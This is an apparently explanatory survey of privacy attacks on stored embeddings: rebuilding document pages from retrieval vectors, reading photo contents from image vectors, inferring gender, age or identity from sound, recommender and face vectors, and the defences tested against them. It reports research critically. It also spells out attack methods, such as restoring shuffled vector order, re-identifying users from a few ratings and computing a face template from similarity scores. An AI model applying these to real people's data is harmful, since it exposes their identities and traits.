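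The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the sensitive tokens. Without the vectors, the same generator recovered 0.1% of the words. The most similar page in the attacker's public collection is a stricter baseline. It contained 23% of the words and 15% of the sensitive tokens, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. The attack's advantage over this baseline is therefore larger for sensitive tokens than for words in general.

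To measure how closely a redrawn page resembled its source, Liu and colleagues encoded the redrawn page and used the result to search an index of 19,252 pages. The source ranked first in 98.4% of cases, and in 97.7% when they used a different encoder for the comparison. The search has little use as an attack, because anyone who already has a document can encode it and find its match directly. It is also easier to pass than a reading test, since three quarters of the 44 redrawn pages with less than a tenth of the original words still led to the right source.

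In one table of statistics by country, the attack recovered 59 of 60 numbers exactly and changed the other from 58 to 53. In a company filing by L'Oréal, it recovered one registration number legibly but added a digit to another and got a letter of the company's name wrong. Because of such errors, an attacker can't trust any single digit. Liu and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show typical quality. Redrawing a page several times from different noise might help filter out errors, because two versions of the same page agreed mainly on text that was really there, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

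A thief doesn't need to reconstruct pages from the vectors if the database keeps readable text beside each one, as Legit Security found to be usual. The attack matters when the owner stores the index separately from the pages, for example in a backup or in a hosted database that only points to page images under tighter access control.

### Shuffling and pooling

Since the search ignores the order of the patches, an owner can shuffle their vectors without reducing search quality. A page of 1,241 vectors has more than 10³³⁰⁰ possible orders, so an attacker cannot try them all. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on shuffled vectors, it recovered 8% of the words, and the source page ranked first for only 3.8% of the redrawn pages.

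Shuffling fails because the encoder computes each vector from its patch in the context of the whole page, so the vector partly reflects where the patch was. The attacker encodes public pages, for which the order is known, and trains a position model to predict each vector's row and column. The model may predict the same place for several vectors, so the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, assigns each vector its own slot while minimizing the total squared distance from the predictions. Training the position model took less than an hour.

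The restored order is rough, with vectors on average 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns from their true places, compared with about 13 rows and 11 columns in a random order. Even so, this order raises the share of source pages ranked first from 3.8% to 93.5%. Text is recovered less well because whole lines appear at the wrong height. The redrawn pages contain 23% of the words, no more than the most similar public page, but they contain more of the sensitive tokens.

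Recovering the words on a page requires more exact vector positions than identifying the page. When Liu and colleagues shifted vectors by random errors of about one row and one column, word recovery fell by nearly half, to 25%, but the source page still ranked first in 95% of cases. Shuffling therefore still hides much of the wording from this attack. But it failed to protect the token vectors that language models cache. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got around it with prompts that repeat a single token.

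Pooling replaces groups of similar vectors with their averages. Owners already use it to save space. *Beyond Patch Aggregation* (2025) estimates that the vectors for a million pages take up about 262 gigabytes. Many patches show little but blank background, so merging their vectors loses little. In tests by Liu and colleagues, keeping a third of the vectors reduced search quality by 0.8%, and keeping a ninth reduced it by 2.2%. The loss varies with the documents, and was 5.2% for French financial filings when only a ninth of the vectors were kept.

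| Stored vectors | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reading order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Shuffled, order not restored | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, order restored | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Pooled to a third | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled to a ninth | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Most similar public page, for comparison | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

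The attack did not defeat pooling. A pooled vector averages patches from different parts of a page, so it has no single original position and the position model doesn't carry over. Liu and colleagues did not try to estimate positions for pooled vectors, though they leave open the idea of predicting a range of likely positions for each average. They warn that their failure is not evidence of safety. Shuffling gave similarly low scores before the attacker had a position model. Pooled vectors also retain some information about the page. With a third of the vectors left, the source page's median rank was 496 out of 19,252, compared with about 9,600 by chance.

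The same attack worked less well on another public encoder, ColQwen3.5-4.5B. With vectors in reading order, the source page ranked first for 70% of the redrawn pages, but the redrawn pages contained only 8% of the source's words, compared with 22% for the most similar public page. When the vectors were shuffled, restoring their order raised the share ranked first from 0.6% to only 11%. Wrong guesses about the page shape explain part of the difference between the encoders, since giving the attacker the true shape raised the share for unshuffled vectors to 82%. The smaller training set does not explain the difference, because an attack on the first encoder with a similarly small set recovered 56% of the words. ColQwen3.5-4.5B uses a lower-resolution image and stores fewer vectors per page, but Liu and colleagues could not tell which of its properties made it leak less.

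### Photographs and their meaning

An attacker can also rebuild photographs from patch vectors. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) did this with vectors from CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions. The rebuilt pictures preserved the layout and people's poses, and often their approximate age and facial expression. The team then trained a filter to remove the detail needed for rebuilding while keeping the type of scene recognisable. Faces became unrecognisable, but a classifier still identified the scene in 82.9% of photographs, compared with 83.4% without the filter.

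Many image search systems keep only one vector per photograph. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, argue that such a vector can reveal what a photograph shows even if nobody can rebuild the picture. Image encoders place a photograph near others with similar content and near words that describe it. An attacker who can find those neighbours can read off the description. Their method, SLImE, has five steps:

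1. The attacker collects about 122,000 public photographs with captions and reduces the captions to short tags, such as "wooden table" or "dining room".
2. The attacker encodes the photographs and tags with an encoder of their own, and trains a ranking model to find the tags that fit an image vector.
3. A matrix W converts the victim's vectors into the space of the attacker's encoder.
4. The ranking model picks the ten best tags for each converted vector, and a language model writes captions from them.
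5. An image generator draws a rough picture from the converted vector, and a model that can read images lists the objects, their relations and the type of scene, with the tags and captions as optional extra clues.

Much as in Zero2Text, the attacker fits W to pairs of vectors that the two encoders produced for the same known photographs. The attacker needs these pairs, although Chen and colleagues describe the attack as needing no access to the victim's encoder. The easiest way to get them is to send public photographs to that encoder, which is possible for all four that Chen and colleagues attacked: CLIP and products from Google, Cohere and Nomic.

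In one example, the photograph shows an apartment kitchen with a wooden table, black chairs and metal shelves. The attacker's own vector for it produces tags including "kitchen table", "yellow kitchen" and "kitchen chair". The victim's converted vector produces tags including "kitchen table", "open kitchen", "counter space" and "apartment kitchen". Only two of the ten tags in each list match exactly, but both lists describe a kitchen.

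Chen and colleagues therefore count near matches as well. They define a tag's neighbourhood as the m tags most similar to it. Recall is the share of tags from the attacker's own vector that have a neighbour among the tags from the converted vector. Precision is the share of tags from the converted vector that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one tag from the attacker's own vector. F1, which combines the two, stayed below 0.25 for exact matches but reached about 0.8 with neighbourhoods of 50 tags, 30 retrieved tags per photograph and 10,000 known pairs.

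The measure is generous because up to 1,500 tags can count as correct (50 neighbours for each of 30 tags). It also compares the two encoders with each other, and they could agree on a wrong description. F1 was much lower when Chen and colleagues compared the retrieved tags with tags from human captions.

They also report that a single known pair is enough for captions to score above 20 on Rouge-L. That score is weak evidence of a leak. If the known photograph has the vector a in the victim's space and b in the attacker's, the smallest matrix that fits the pair is W = aᵀb/‖a‖². It converts any other vector v to

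vW = (v · a / ‖a‖²) b

Every converted vector is thus a multiple of b. The ranking ignores length, so as long as v · a is positive, the attacker gets the same tags whether the photograph shows a kitchen or a beach. Using the same set of captions for every photograph earns a score of about 20. SLImE borrows ALGEN's alignment method, so ALGEN's score of 10 from a single pair may be equally uninformative. With 10,000 pairs, SLImE's score rose to nearly 50, and that increase does reflect information in the vectors. A language model given the true tags wrote the comparison captions. Scores against captions written by people were lower, between 10 and 30.

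SLImE identified scenes more reliably than their contents. F1 for the type of scene was about 0.75 to 0.88, while SLImE recovered nearly half the objects from the rough pictures alone. Exact relations, such as a microwave on a shelf, were much harder to recover, and F1 was at most 0.10 with two of the three image-reading models. The correct answers in these tests came from the same image-reading models, applied to the original photographs and captions, so shared mistakes could raise the scores.

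For the kitchen photograph, the attack found six of the twelve objects listed for the original, including the table, the sink and the window. It missed the refrigerator, the microwave and the sofa, and added a potted plant. An image generator given only the word "kitchen" would probably draw most of the six, so the object scores may partly measure how typical a room is. Testing the attack on photographs of the same type of room with different contents would show how much of the score comes from typical contents and how much from the stored vector.

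The method also worked on photographs from another collection. Its Rouge-L scores against human captions were 35 to 39 for subjects close to those in the training photographs and 32 to 36 for less familiar ones.

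## Personal traits in sound and recommender vectors

An attacker can infer someone's gender or age from an embedding without reconstructing the original photograph or sentence, as long as the trait affects the vector. Encoders often learn features that predict such traits, even when the traits are irrelevant to the task they were trained for. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*.

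Song and Shmatikov trained one network to tell men from women in small photographs of faces. Its last layer before the output produces a vector for each photograph. They ran photographs of people whose race they knew through this network and trained a second network to predict race from the vectors. The second network was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in these photographs (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the first network's predictions of gender can't explain the result.

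Song and Shmatikov found similar leaks in six other collections. Using vectors from another gender classifier, they picked the right person out of 500 for 34% of photographs, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Using vectors from a network that estimated the ages of Twitter users, they picked the right writer out of 151 for 38% of tweets, compared with 7% for guessing.

The attack can work even when the trait doesn't vary in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then gave them faces of all four races. The attack still predicted race correctly 61% to 62% of the time. The usual methods for removing a trait during training could not have prevented this, because they need examples of each group.

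### Why models overlearn

A network that distinguishes men from women has to measure edges, shapes and textures, and these measurements also help to distinguish individuals. Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to recognise gender with networks trained to recognise race or identity. The networks' lower layers computed very similar features, and the similarity appeared early in training.

They suspect that varied training data makes overlearning worse. When they trained a gender classifier on the same number of photographs but of 500 people instead of 50, its layers changed more from their random starting state. The network may need more general features to handle more varied faces, but this is a conjecture.

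Even an untrained network's output preserves some information about a face, so accuracy better than guessing doesn't prove that training created the leak. In a more informative experiment, Song and Shmatikov reused the layers of a trained network for a new task and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same few examples. With 4% as many examples as in the original training, the reused gender classifier identified people 15 percentage points more accurately than the new network, so it had learned something useful about identity. Reusing a network trained on medical records made almost no difference to predicting patients' ages, so the leak of age from its vectors may owe little to training.

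### Voices in household-sound vectors

Smart speakers and wearables use sound encoders to detect alarms, breaking glass or coughs. If someone is talking nearby, their voice also affects the vector. Chhaglani tested four such encoders, CLAP, PANNs, AST and YAMNet, on 100 two-second clips of speech from five people. The attacker received one labelled enrolment clip per person and had to identify the speakers in 25 new clips. Chhaglani repeated this ten times with different clips.

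| Encoder | Numbers per vector | Speaker identification | Gender | Correlation with speaker vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 512 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| AST | 768 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The speaker and gender scores are balanced accuracies, for which chance is 0.20 for speaker and 0.50 for gender. Two seconds of speech were enough to identify speakers well above chance from every encoder's vectors. CLAP leaked the most even though its vectors are the shortest, so an owner can't judge the risk from a vector's length.

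The last column gives the average correlation with vectors from ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker encoder that Chhaglani used for comparison. With 100 clips and ten components on each side, two unrelated sets of vectors would average about 0.4 by chance, so the overlap is real but smaller than it looks. An auditor can calculate the correlation without knowing who is speaking, so it would be a convenient first check. Ranking the encoders by correlation gives the same order as the identification attack, but two random rankings of four encoders would agree one time in 24, and AST and YAMNet are almost tied.

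The speaker test used only five people, and picking one voice from five is much easier than picking one from a thousand. Repeating the test with the same five people doesn't show how well it would work on others. The gender scores are weaker evidence still, because the same speakers appear in the training and test clips. Volunteers recorded the clips, which come from Common Voice, on their own devices, so the probe may also have recognised microphones or rooms. In a real home, speech would often be distant or mixed with other sounds, which could make speakers harder to identify.

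### Replacing a speaker's vector

A speaker encoder is meant to capture identity, which suggests a way to disguise a recording: replace the speaker's vector and generate the speech again in the new voice. Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, tested a widely used method of this kind from the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition. The method has three steps:

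1. It splits a recording into a speaker vector, called an x-vector, the pitch, and features that represent the spoken words.
2. It finds the 200 vectors in a public pool that are farthest from the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
3. It generates new speech from this average, the original pitch and the word features.

The average sounds like a different person, but it still depends on the original speaker, because the original vector determines which 200 vectors are farthest away. The attacker exploits this by running recordings of 29 suspects through the same process, extracting a speaker vector from each result, and choosing the suspect whose vector is closest to that of the disguised recording. The attack requires no training. The recordings that Bauer and colleagues gave the attacker were not the ones that the speaker had disguised.

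| Replacement vector | Speaker identified | Speaker identified with pitch and word features fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 from the 200 farthest | 76% | 93% |
| Average of 100 from the 200 nearest | 78% | 93% |
| Average of 100 from the whole pool | 46% | 3.5% |
| One random vector from the pool | 11% | 3.4% |

The attack identified 46% of speakers after random averaging, compared with 3.4% for guessing, even though a randomly chosen replacement contains no information about the speaker. Bauer and colleagues traced this to the pitch and word features, which the method copies from the original recording. When they gave the speech generator the same pitch and word features for every speaker, success with random replacements fell to chance.

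For replacements chosen by distance, fixing those features instead raised success to 93%, presumably because differences in pitch and wording no longer obscured the differences between the replacement vectors. A secure system would therefore have to choose the replacement independently of the speaker and remove identity from everything else it copies. Fixing the features was only a diagnostic test, since a system that did so in practice would make everyone say the same words.

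Bauer and colleagues also trained a neural network to identify speakers from disguised audio. It recognised only 20% of the speakers disguised with the 200 farthest vectors, so an evaluator who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the protection.

Pitch and rhythm can still reveal who is speaking after a voice is anonymized. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026), a network given only a recording's pitch identified the speaker 79% of the time. One system in the study encodes pitch and rhythm with a learned module instead of copying the pitch. After further training of that system, speakers could be identified from these features 9% of the time, down from 37%, but this training can't help systems that copy the pitch directly.

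Accent can also help identify a speaker after anonymisation. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) tested seven anonymisers with several kinds of speaker vector. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject genuine matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives a rate of 50%. For the weakest anonymiser, the rate was 36% with a standard encoder that relies mainly on tone of voice, but 22% with another encoder. The paper attributes such differences to accent, rhythm and speaking style, which anonymisers change less than tone.

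Some speakers want a service to recognise them without learning their sex. Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) altered x-vectors to hide this trait in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*. They measured the leak by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.55, while the equal error rate for recognising speakers rose only from 1.7% to 2.4%. But the classifier had been trained on unaltered vectors, and they warn that one trained on altered vectors might still identify a speaker's sex.

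### How clicks become a user vector

A recommender can learn its user and item vectors from clicks alone, often starting from random numbers. In a simple version, it estimates the probability that a user with vector p will choose an item with vector q as

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−p·q))

Training compares s with the record r, which is 1 if the user chose the item and 0 if not, and then adjusts the user's vector:

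p ← p + η(r − s)q

Here η is a small step size. Suppose a user's vector starts at (0, 0) and the user clicks on a film at (2, 0). The estimate was 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the user's vector moves to (0.1, 0), towards the film. A film that the user didn't choose moves the user's vector away from it. For star ratings, the system can predict the number of stars instead and correct its error in the same way. It also adjusts the item vectors, so people with similar tastes end up close together.

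If women in the data watch some films more often than men do, their vectors end up closer to the vectors for those films. The system never receives anyone's gender, but an attacker who knows the gender of some users can train a classifier to predict the gender of the rest from their vectors.

In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict users' gender and age from the vectors of three recommenders. On MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.75 for gender and 0.57 to 0.62 for age in three groups, where chance is 0.33. On listening records from nearly 20,000 Last.fm users, it was 0.62 to 0.68 for gender but at chance for age.

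The attacker in these tests already knew the trait for 80% of the users, which is more than most attackers would know. Only 28% of MovieLens users are women, so if a classifier correctly labels 75% of the men and 75% of the women, 54% of the users it labels as women are women.

Other platforms may leak less. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran similar attacks on data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which hides what its user features mean. For a feature with seven possible values, the attack did no better than guessing.

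### Removing a trait from user vectors

The best-known removal method is adversarial training, which makes the recommender compete with a classifier. The recommender encodes each user's history as a vector, and the classifier, called the adversary, tries to predict the user's gender from it. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, L_adv, while the encoder learns to minimise

L_rec − λL_adv

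where L_rec is the recommendation error and λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary. The owner needs to know some users' genders to train the adversary, so hiding the trait requires collecting it.

In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) reduced the balanced accuracy of an attack that infers users' gender from 0.71 to 0.57 on films and from 0.72 to 0.61 on music. Recommendation quality, measured by NDCG, fell from 0.621 to 0.593 on films and from 0.211 to 0.206 on music. NDCG is higher when the items a user chose appear nearer the top of the list. An ordinary recommender trained for as long did no better, so most of the drop came from the longer training.

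During training, the adversary's performance on the film data fell close to chance, but new attackers trained on the finished vectors did consistently better. Song and Shmatikov found that an attacker can sometimes undo part of the removal. Adversarial training had reduced the accuracy of their attack, which inferred race from face vectors, from 62% to 53%. They then trained a network to convert the altered vectors into approximations of unaltered ones, and accuracy rose to 59%.

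Removing one trait from a vector may leave another almost untouched. In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) found that removing only age from the film vectors left gender predictable with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.70 before. Targeting both traits at once, with the settings that best hid gender, reduced this accuracy to 0.57 on films and 0.53 on music. Ranking quality (NDCG) fell by about 2% on films and 3% on music. The average error in predicting age rose by 17% on films but hardly changed on music, where taste may be a poor predictor of the ages people declare.

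Newer methods appear to hide traits with smaller trade-offs. LEGO, a method by Yu and colleagues, starts from finished user vectors. For each trait, it shifts the vectors to reduce an estimate of their mutual information with that trait, while keeping them within a set distance of the originals. It then takes a weighted average of the versions for the different traits. The results below are for gender on MovieLens 1M with LightGCN, a recommender that treats users and films as a network.

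| Method | Balanced accuracy for gender | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.3% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 66.3% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 2.2% |
| Aligning the groups' vectors | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| LEGO | 51.2% | 4.5% |

Across all their tests, Yu and colleagues report average NDCG losses of 48% for noise, 30% for adversarial training, 6% for alignment and 3% for LEGO. Their version of adversarial training reduced recommendation quality far more than the version used by Ganhör and colleagues, possibly because they adapted it to recommenders it was not designed for. LEGO hid traits less thoroughly when it had to hide several at once. With gender, age and occupation together, the average accuracy of attacks on the same recommender fell only from 48% to 39%.

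Feng and colleagues' method, RAID, pulls the vectors of different groups towards a common distribution during training. It brought the attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender to 0.50, which is chance level, on both films and music. This could mean that the vectors no longer reveal gender, or that the attacker's classifier failed to learn.

Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, give a further reason to doubt perfect scores. Most evaluations test users who were already in the recommender's training data. A model can learn to remove signs of those users' traits from their vectors without being able to do the same for new users. This concern seems to apply to LEGO and RAID, which both adjust the vectors of known users. When Vassøy and colleagues tested only new users on MovieLens, even their best method left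 both gender and age predictable with an AUC of about 0.6.

At that level, the recommendations hardly differed between the groups, but the vectors still revealed the traits. An owner who checks only the recommendations could miss a leak in the stored vectors. Without such protection, the recommendations can also reveal traits. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) uses them as the starting point for inferring gender, age, occupation and other traits.

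### From film vectors to viewing histories

Recommenders also store vectors for items, often computed from written descriptions. These vectors can help identify users. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) considers an attacker who has the item vectors and knows the encoder. The attacker encodes public titles or descriptions and looks for the closest match to each stored vector.

They scored the attack by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right item's position in the ranking, so always ranking it first scores 1. With 5,000 films and a popular small encoder, an attacker who had only the titles scored 0.99 if the owner had encoded titles and descriptions together, and 0.86 if the owner had encoded only descriptions. Random ranking would score about 0.002. The attack was less accurate on books, scoring 0.90 and 0.58.

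Suppose the attacker also has a table of ratings without names and knows a few of a particular person's ratings, perhaps from public reviews. For each user in the table, the attacker compares each film the person is known to have rated with the films that user gave the same number of stars, takes the highest similarity, and adds up the results. The user with the highest total is the most likely match, and the attacker can then read the rest of that person's ratings from the table. Beková and Alves found that a few known ratings were often enough.

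They also had a language model rewrite the film descriptions without names or other obvious clues. The title attack's score on 5,000 films fell to 0.08, but an attacker with full descriptions still scored 0.33 and could re-identify users effectively. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommender worse at predicting ratings.

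## Face templates

Face recognition systems exist to tell people apart, so their templates have to preserve identity, whatever else the owner tries to remove from them, whereas a recommender can suggest films without identifying its users.

Storing a person's template is called enrolment. At verification, someone claims to be that person, and the system accepts the claim if the cosine similarity between the template and the vector of a new photograph reaches a set threshold.

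The true match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that reach the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach it. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a true match rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding false match rate. At a false match rate of 10⁻³, the system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a door lock, but a search through a million templates at the same threshold would return about 1,000 strangers. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) uses 10⁻⁶ as its standard for high-security systems, following the US standards institute NIST.

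### What a template reveals besides identity

Traits such as gender, age and hair colour are called soft biometrics, because they describe a person but are not enough to identify them. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tested how many of these traits a classifier could predict from templates. They used two encoders, FaceNet, which produces 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, which produces 512. The photographs came from CelebA, which has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, and LFW, which has 13,000 pictures labelled with 73. The total of 113 attributes counts traits labelled in both collections, such as gender and glasses, twice.

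Terhörst and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of the data and tested it on different people in the remaining 30%, so it could not succeed by recognising someone it had already seen. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all the test photographs, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half where the classifier was most confident. To measure confidence, they ran the classifier 100 times on each template, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and checked how strongly and consistently it gave the same answer.

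By this standard, 74 of the 113 attributes were predictable, 39 of them easily. The table gives some of the balanced accuracies on all the CelebA test photographs.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Glasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Baldness | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Youth | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |
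| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Glasses, hats and hairstyles were among the easiest attributes to read from the templates, even though a good recognition system should ignore them because people change them from day to day. The shape of the eyes and face, which lasts, was among the hardest. Inconsistent labels may explain part of this difference, since they lower any classifier's score and people probably disagree more about who has an oval face than about who is wearing a hat.

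Some of the 74 attributes are weaker evidence than others. Almost everyone who wears lipstick in CelebA is a woman, so a classifier can predict lipstick partly by recognising gender. Terhörst and colleagues also appear to have classed each attribute by its better result. On LFW, the classifier recognised Black people with a balanced accuracy of 95% from FaceNet templates but only 63% from ArcFace templates, yet the attribute still counts as easily predictable. They blame the gap partly on a shortage of training data, because they had discarded about half of LFW's labels as unreliable.

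Protecting a template does not necessarily hide these traits. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found substantial leaks of soft biometrics from templates protected by compression, added noise and other transformations, and only encryption prevented them. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) rebuilt faces from the templates of systems designed for privacy, and the rebuilt faces still showed skin colour, age and gender.

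### Why a trait cannot be removed completely

Suppose an operator wants templates that identify people but hide their gender. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, give a short proof that no method can fully achieve both. Let Y be a person's identity, C the trait and R the template. If each person has one fixed value of the trait, knowing Y is enough to know C. If the template identifies its owner, knowing R is enough to know Y. Knowing R is therefore enough to know C, and

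H(C|R) = 0

so the template leaves no uncertainty about the trait. Hiding the trait completely would require H(C|R) = H(C), meaning that the template leaves the attacker exactly as uncertain as before. H(C) is greater than zero for any trait that varies between people, so the two requirements contradict each other.

An attacker can infer gender from an unlabelled face template without training a model. If they hold a template labelled with Anna Weber's gender and find an unlabelled one that matches it, they can copy the label to the second template. The attacker makes the same comparison as the recognition system, so the operator can't block this attack without losing the ability to recognise her.

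A face template could identify a person without revealing their gender to an attacker who has not seen that person before. A random membership number does this. Anyone with the membership list can look up the holder's gender, but the number alone doesn't reveal it. An ideal template would likewise be recognisable as one person's and have nothing in common with the templates of other women or other men. Real templates fall short because the encoder computes them from faces, where gender is usually visible. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measure leakage only on people missing from the attacker's training data.

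The proof doesn't apply to glasses or hairstyles, because a person's identity doesn't determine them. An encoder could in principle identify someone perfectly without recording either, so these leaks are avoidable.

### How TEMPER hides gender

TEMPER changes embeddings after the encoder has produced them, so the operator can keep the encoder and doesn't have to photograph everyone again. It turns each embedding x, which has 512 numbers, into a shorter template:

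r = (Wx + b) / ‖Wx + b‖

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for everyone, and the division gives every template a length of 1. At verification, the system transforms the new photograph's embedding the same way before comparing it with the stored template.

W starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Keeping only the first 22 directions, for example, gives a template of 22 numbers that already distinguishes people fairly well. Training then adjusts W and b to make the templates less useful to a classifier trained to predict gender from them, much as in the adversarial training used for recommenders.

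However, a recommender's encoder is rewarded whenever the classifier makes errors, while TEMPER pushes the classifier's predictions towards 50% for each gender. The difference matters because a classifier that is always wrong about a trait with two values reveals it completely, since an attacker can reverse the answers.

The easiest way to confuse the classifier would be to give everyone the same template, which would make recognition impossible. A further term in the training penalises this:

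L_rel = average of (rᵢ · rⱼ − xᵢ · xⱼ)²

The average is taken over pairs of photographs of the same person. For example, the embeddings of two such photographs might have a similarity of 0.7. If everyone had the same template, the similarity between the two photographs' templates would be 1, and the pair would add (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the average. The penalty is smallest when a person's templates are as similar to each other as the original embeddings were.

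With two other parts of the method switched off, adding this term raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% in one test and slightly reduced the leak.

### TEMPER and ten earlier methods

Öztürk and colleagues trained TEMPER and the other methods that need training on the same photographs, using embeddings from an ArcFace encoder. They tested the results on IJB-C, which covers 3,531 people. For each setting of each method, they trained four kinds of attacker on the transformed templates and took the highest balanced accuracy as the gender leakage. Chance is 50%, and they counted anything up to 52.5% as near chance.

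The table shows the highest true match rate, at a false match rate of 10⁻³, that a method achieved without exceeding each level of leakage. With no removal, the true match rate was 97.6% and the leakage was 96.0%.

| Method | Leakage up to 52.5% | Up to 55% | Up to 60% | Up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
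| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

FaRM, first developed for text, spreads out the vectors within each gender. PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the template and realigns them for each comparison. Multi-IVE deletes the components that best predict the trait. Four of the ten earlier methods never brought leakage down to 70%.

When leakage is held near chance, TEMPER has the best result, accepting 82.4% of genuine attempts. It wrongly rejects 176 in 1,000, compared with 24 for a system without any removal. An operator who can accept leakage of up to 55% regains most of the lost accuracy. The gap is wider at a stricter false match rate of 10⁻⁴, where the near-chance result falls to 71.0%.

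Most of the protection comes from making the templates shorter. Cutting them to 22 numbers with PCA alone, which uses no gender labels, reduced leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% and kept a true match rate of 82.3%. At the same length, TEMPER's training reduced leakage to 52.2%. At leakage levels above near-chance, plain PCA did better than at least seven of the ten purpose-built methods.

PE-MIU has the same weakness as shuffled page vectors. When its blocks are large, an attacker with a model of the original embeddings can restore the blocks' order, which brings leakage back to within 11 percentage points of the unprotected level.

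### Why the attacker has to train last

As with recommenders, the accuracy of the classifier used during training is a poor measure of how much information the finished templates leak. In one variant of TEMPER, that classifier predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, which is close to chance, but a new neural network trained on the finished templates reached at least 62.2%. During training, the transformation adapts to one classifier and can move gender information into directions that this classifier has stopped using. An attacker would train on the templates that the operator stores, so an auditor has to do the same.

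Protection also depends on the kind of attacker. LEACE, one of the earlier methods, removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute such as gender. After LEACE was applied, a linear attacker scored 48.0% on gender, but a neural network scored 96.0%, the same as with no protection.

Low leakage can also mean that the templates no longer work for face recognition. At its strongest setting, the PFRNet method brought gender leakage close to chance, but its true match rate was below 0.1% because nearly all the templates had become alike.

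TEMPER's results weakened when Öztürk and colleagues gave the attackers better data. They split the test collections in half by person and trained attackers on one half to attack the other. Gender leakage rose from near chance to 53.6% in one setting but stayed near chance in another. Ethnicity, which they divided into four groups, was harder to hide. TEMPER had kept a true match rate of 79.6% with ethnicity leakage near the chance level of 25%, but none of the settings they retested stayed near chance against the new attackers. In one, leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Each version of TEMPER also hides only one trait, so a template that conceals gender may still reveal ethnicity.

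### Recovering a template from similarity scores

Encryption can stop a thief from reading stored templates, but the system still has to return a result for each comparison. If that result includes the similarity score, an attacker can use the score to calculate the template.

If a template has two numbers and a length of 1, its similarity to (1, 0) is its first coordinate and its similarity to (0, 1) is its second. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 therefore mean the template is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker's vectors don't have to lie along the axes. With (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the same template would score 0.6 and 0.96. The first score is still the first coordinate, so the second coordinate y satisfies 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6y = 0.96, which gives y = 0.8.

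A template t with n numbers needs n scores. The attacker writes the n query vectors as the rows of a matrix Q and the scores as a vector s. Then

Qt = s, so t = Q⁻¹s

This works only if the queries are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A score against (−1, 0), for instance, adds nothing to a score against (1, 0). An ArcFace template has 512 numbers, so 512 independent scores determine it exactly.

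Some systems report the straight-line distance between vectors instead of the cosine. In two dimensions, each distance places the template on a circle around the query, and two circles with different centres meet in at most two points. A third distance, from a query that is not on the line through those centres, shows which point is the template.

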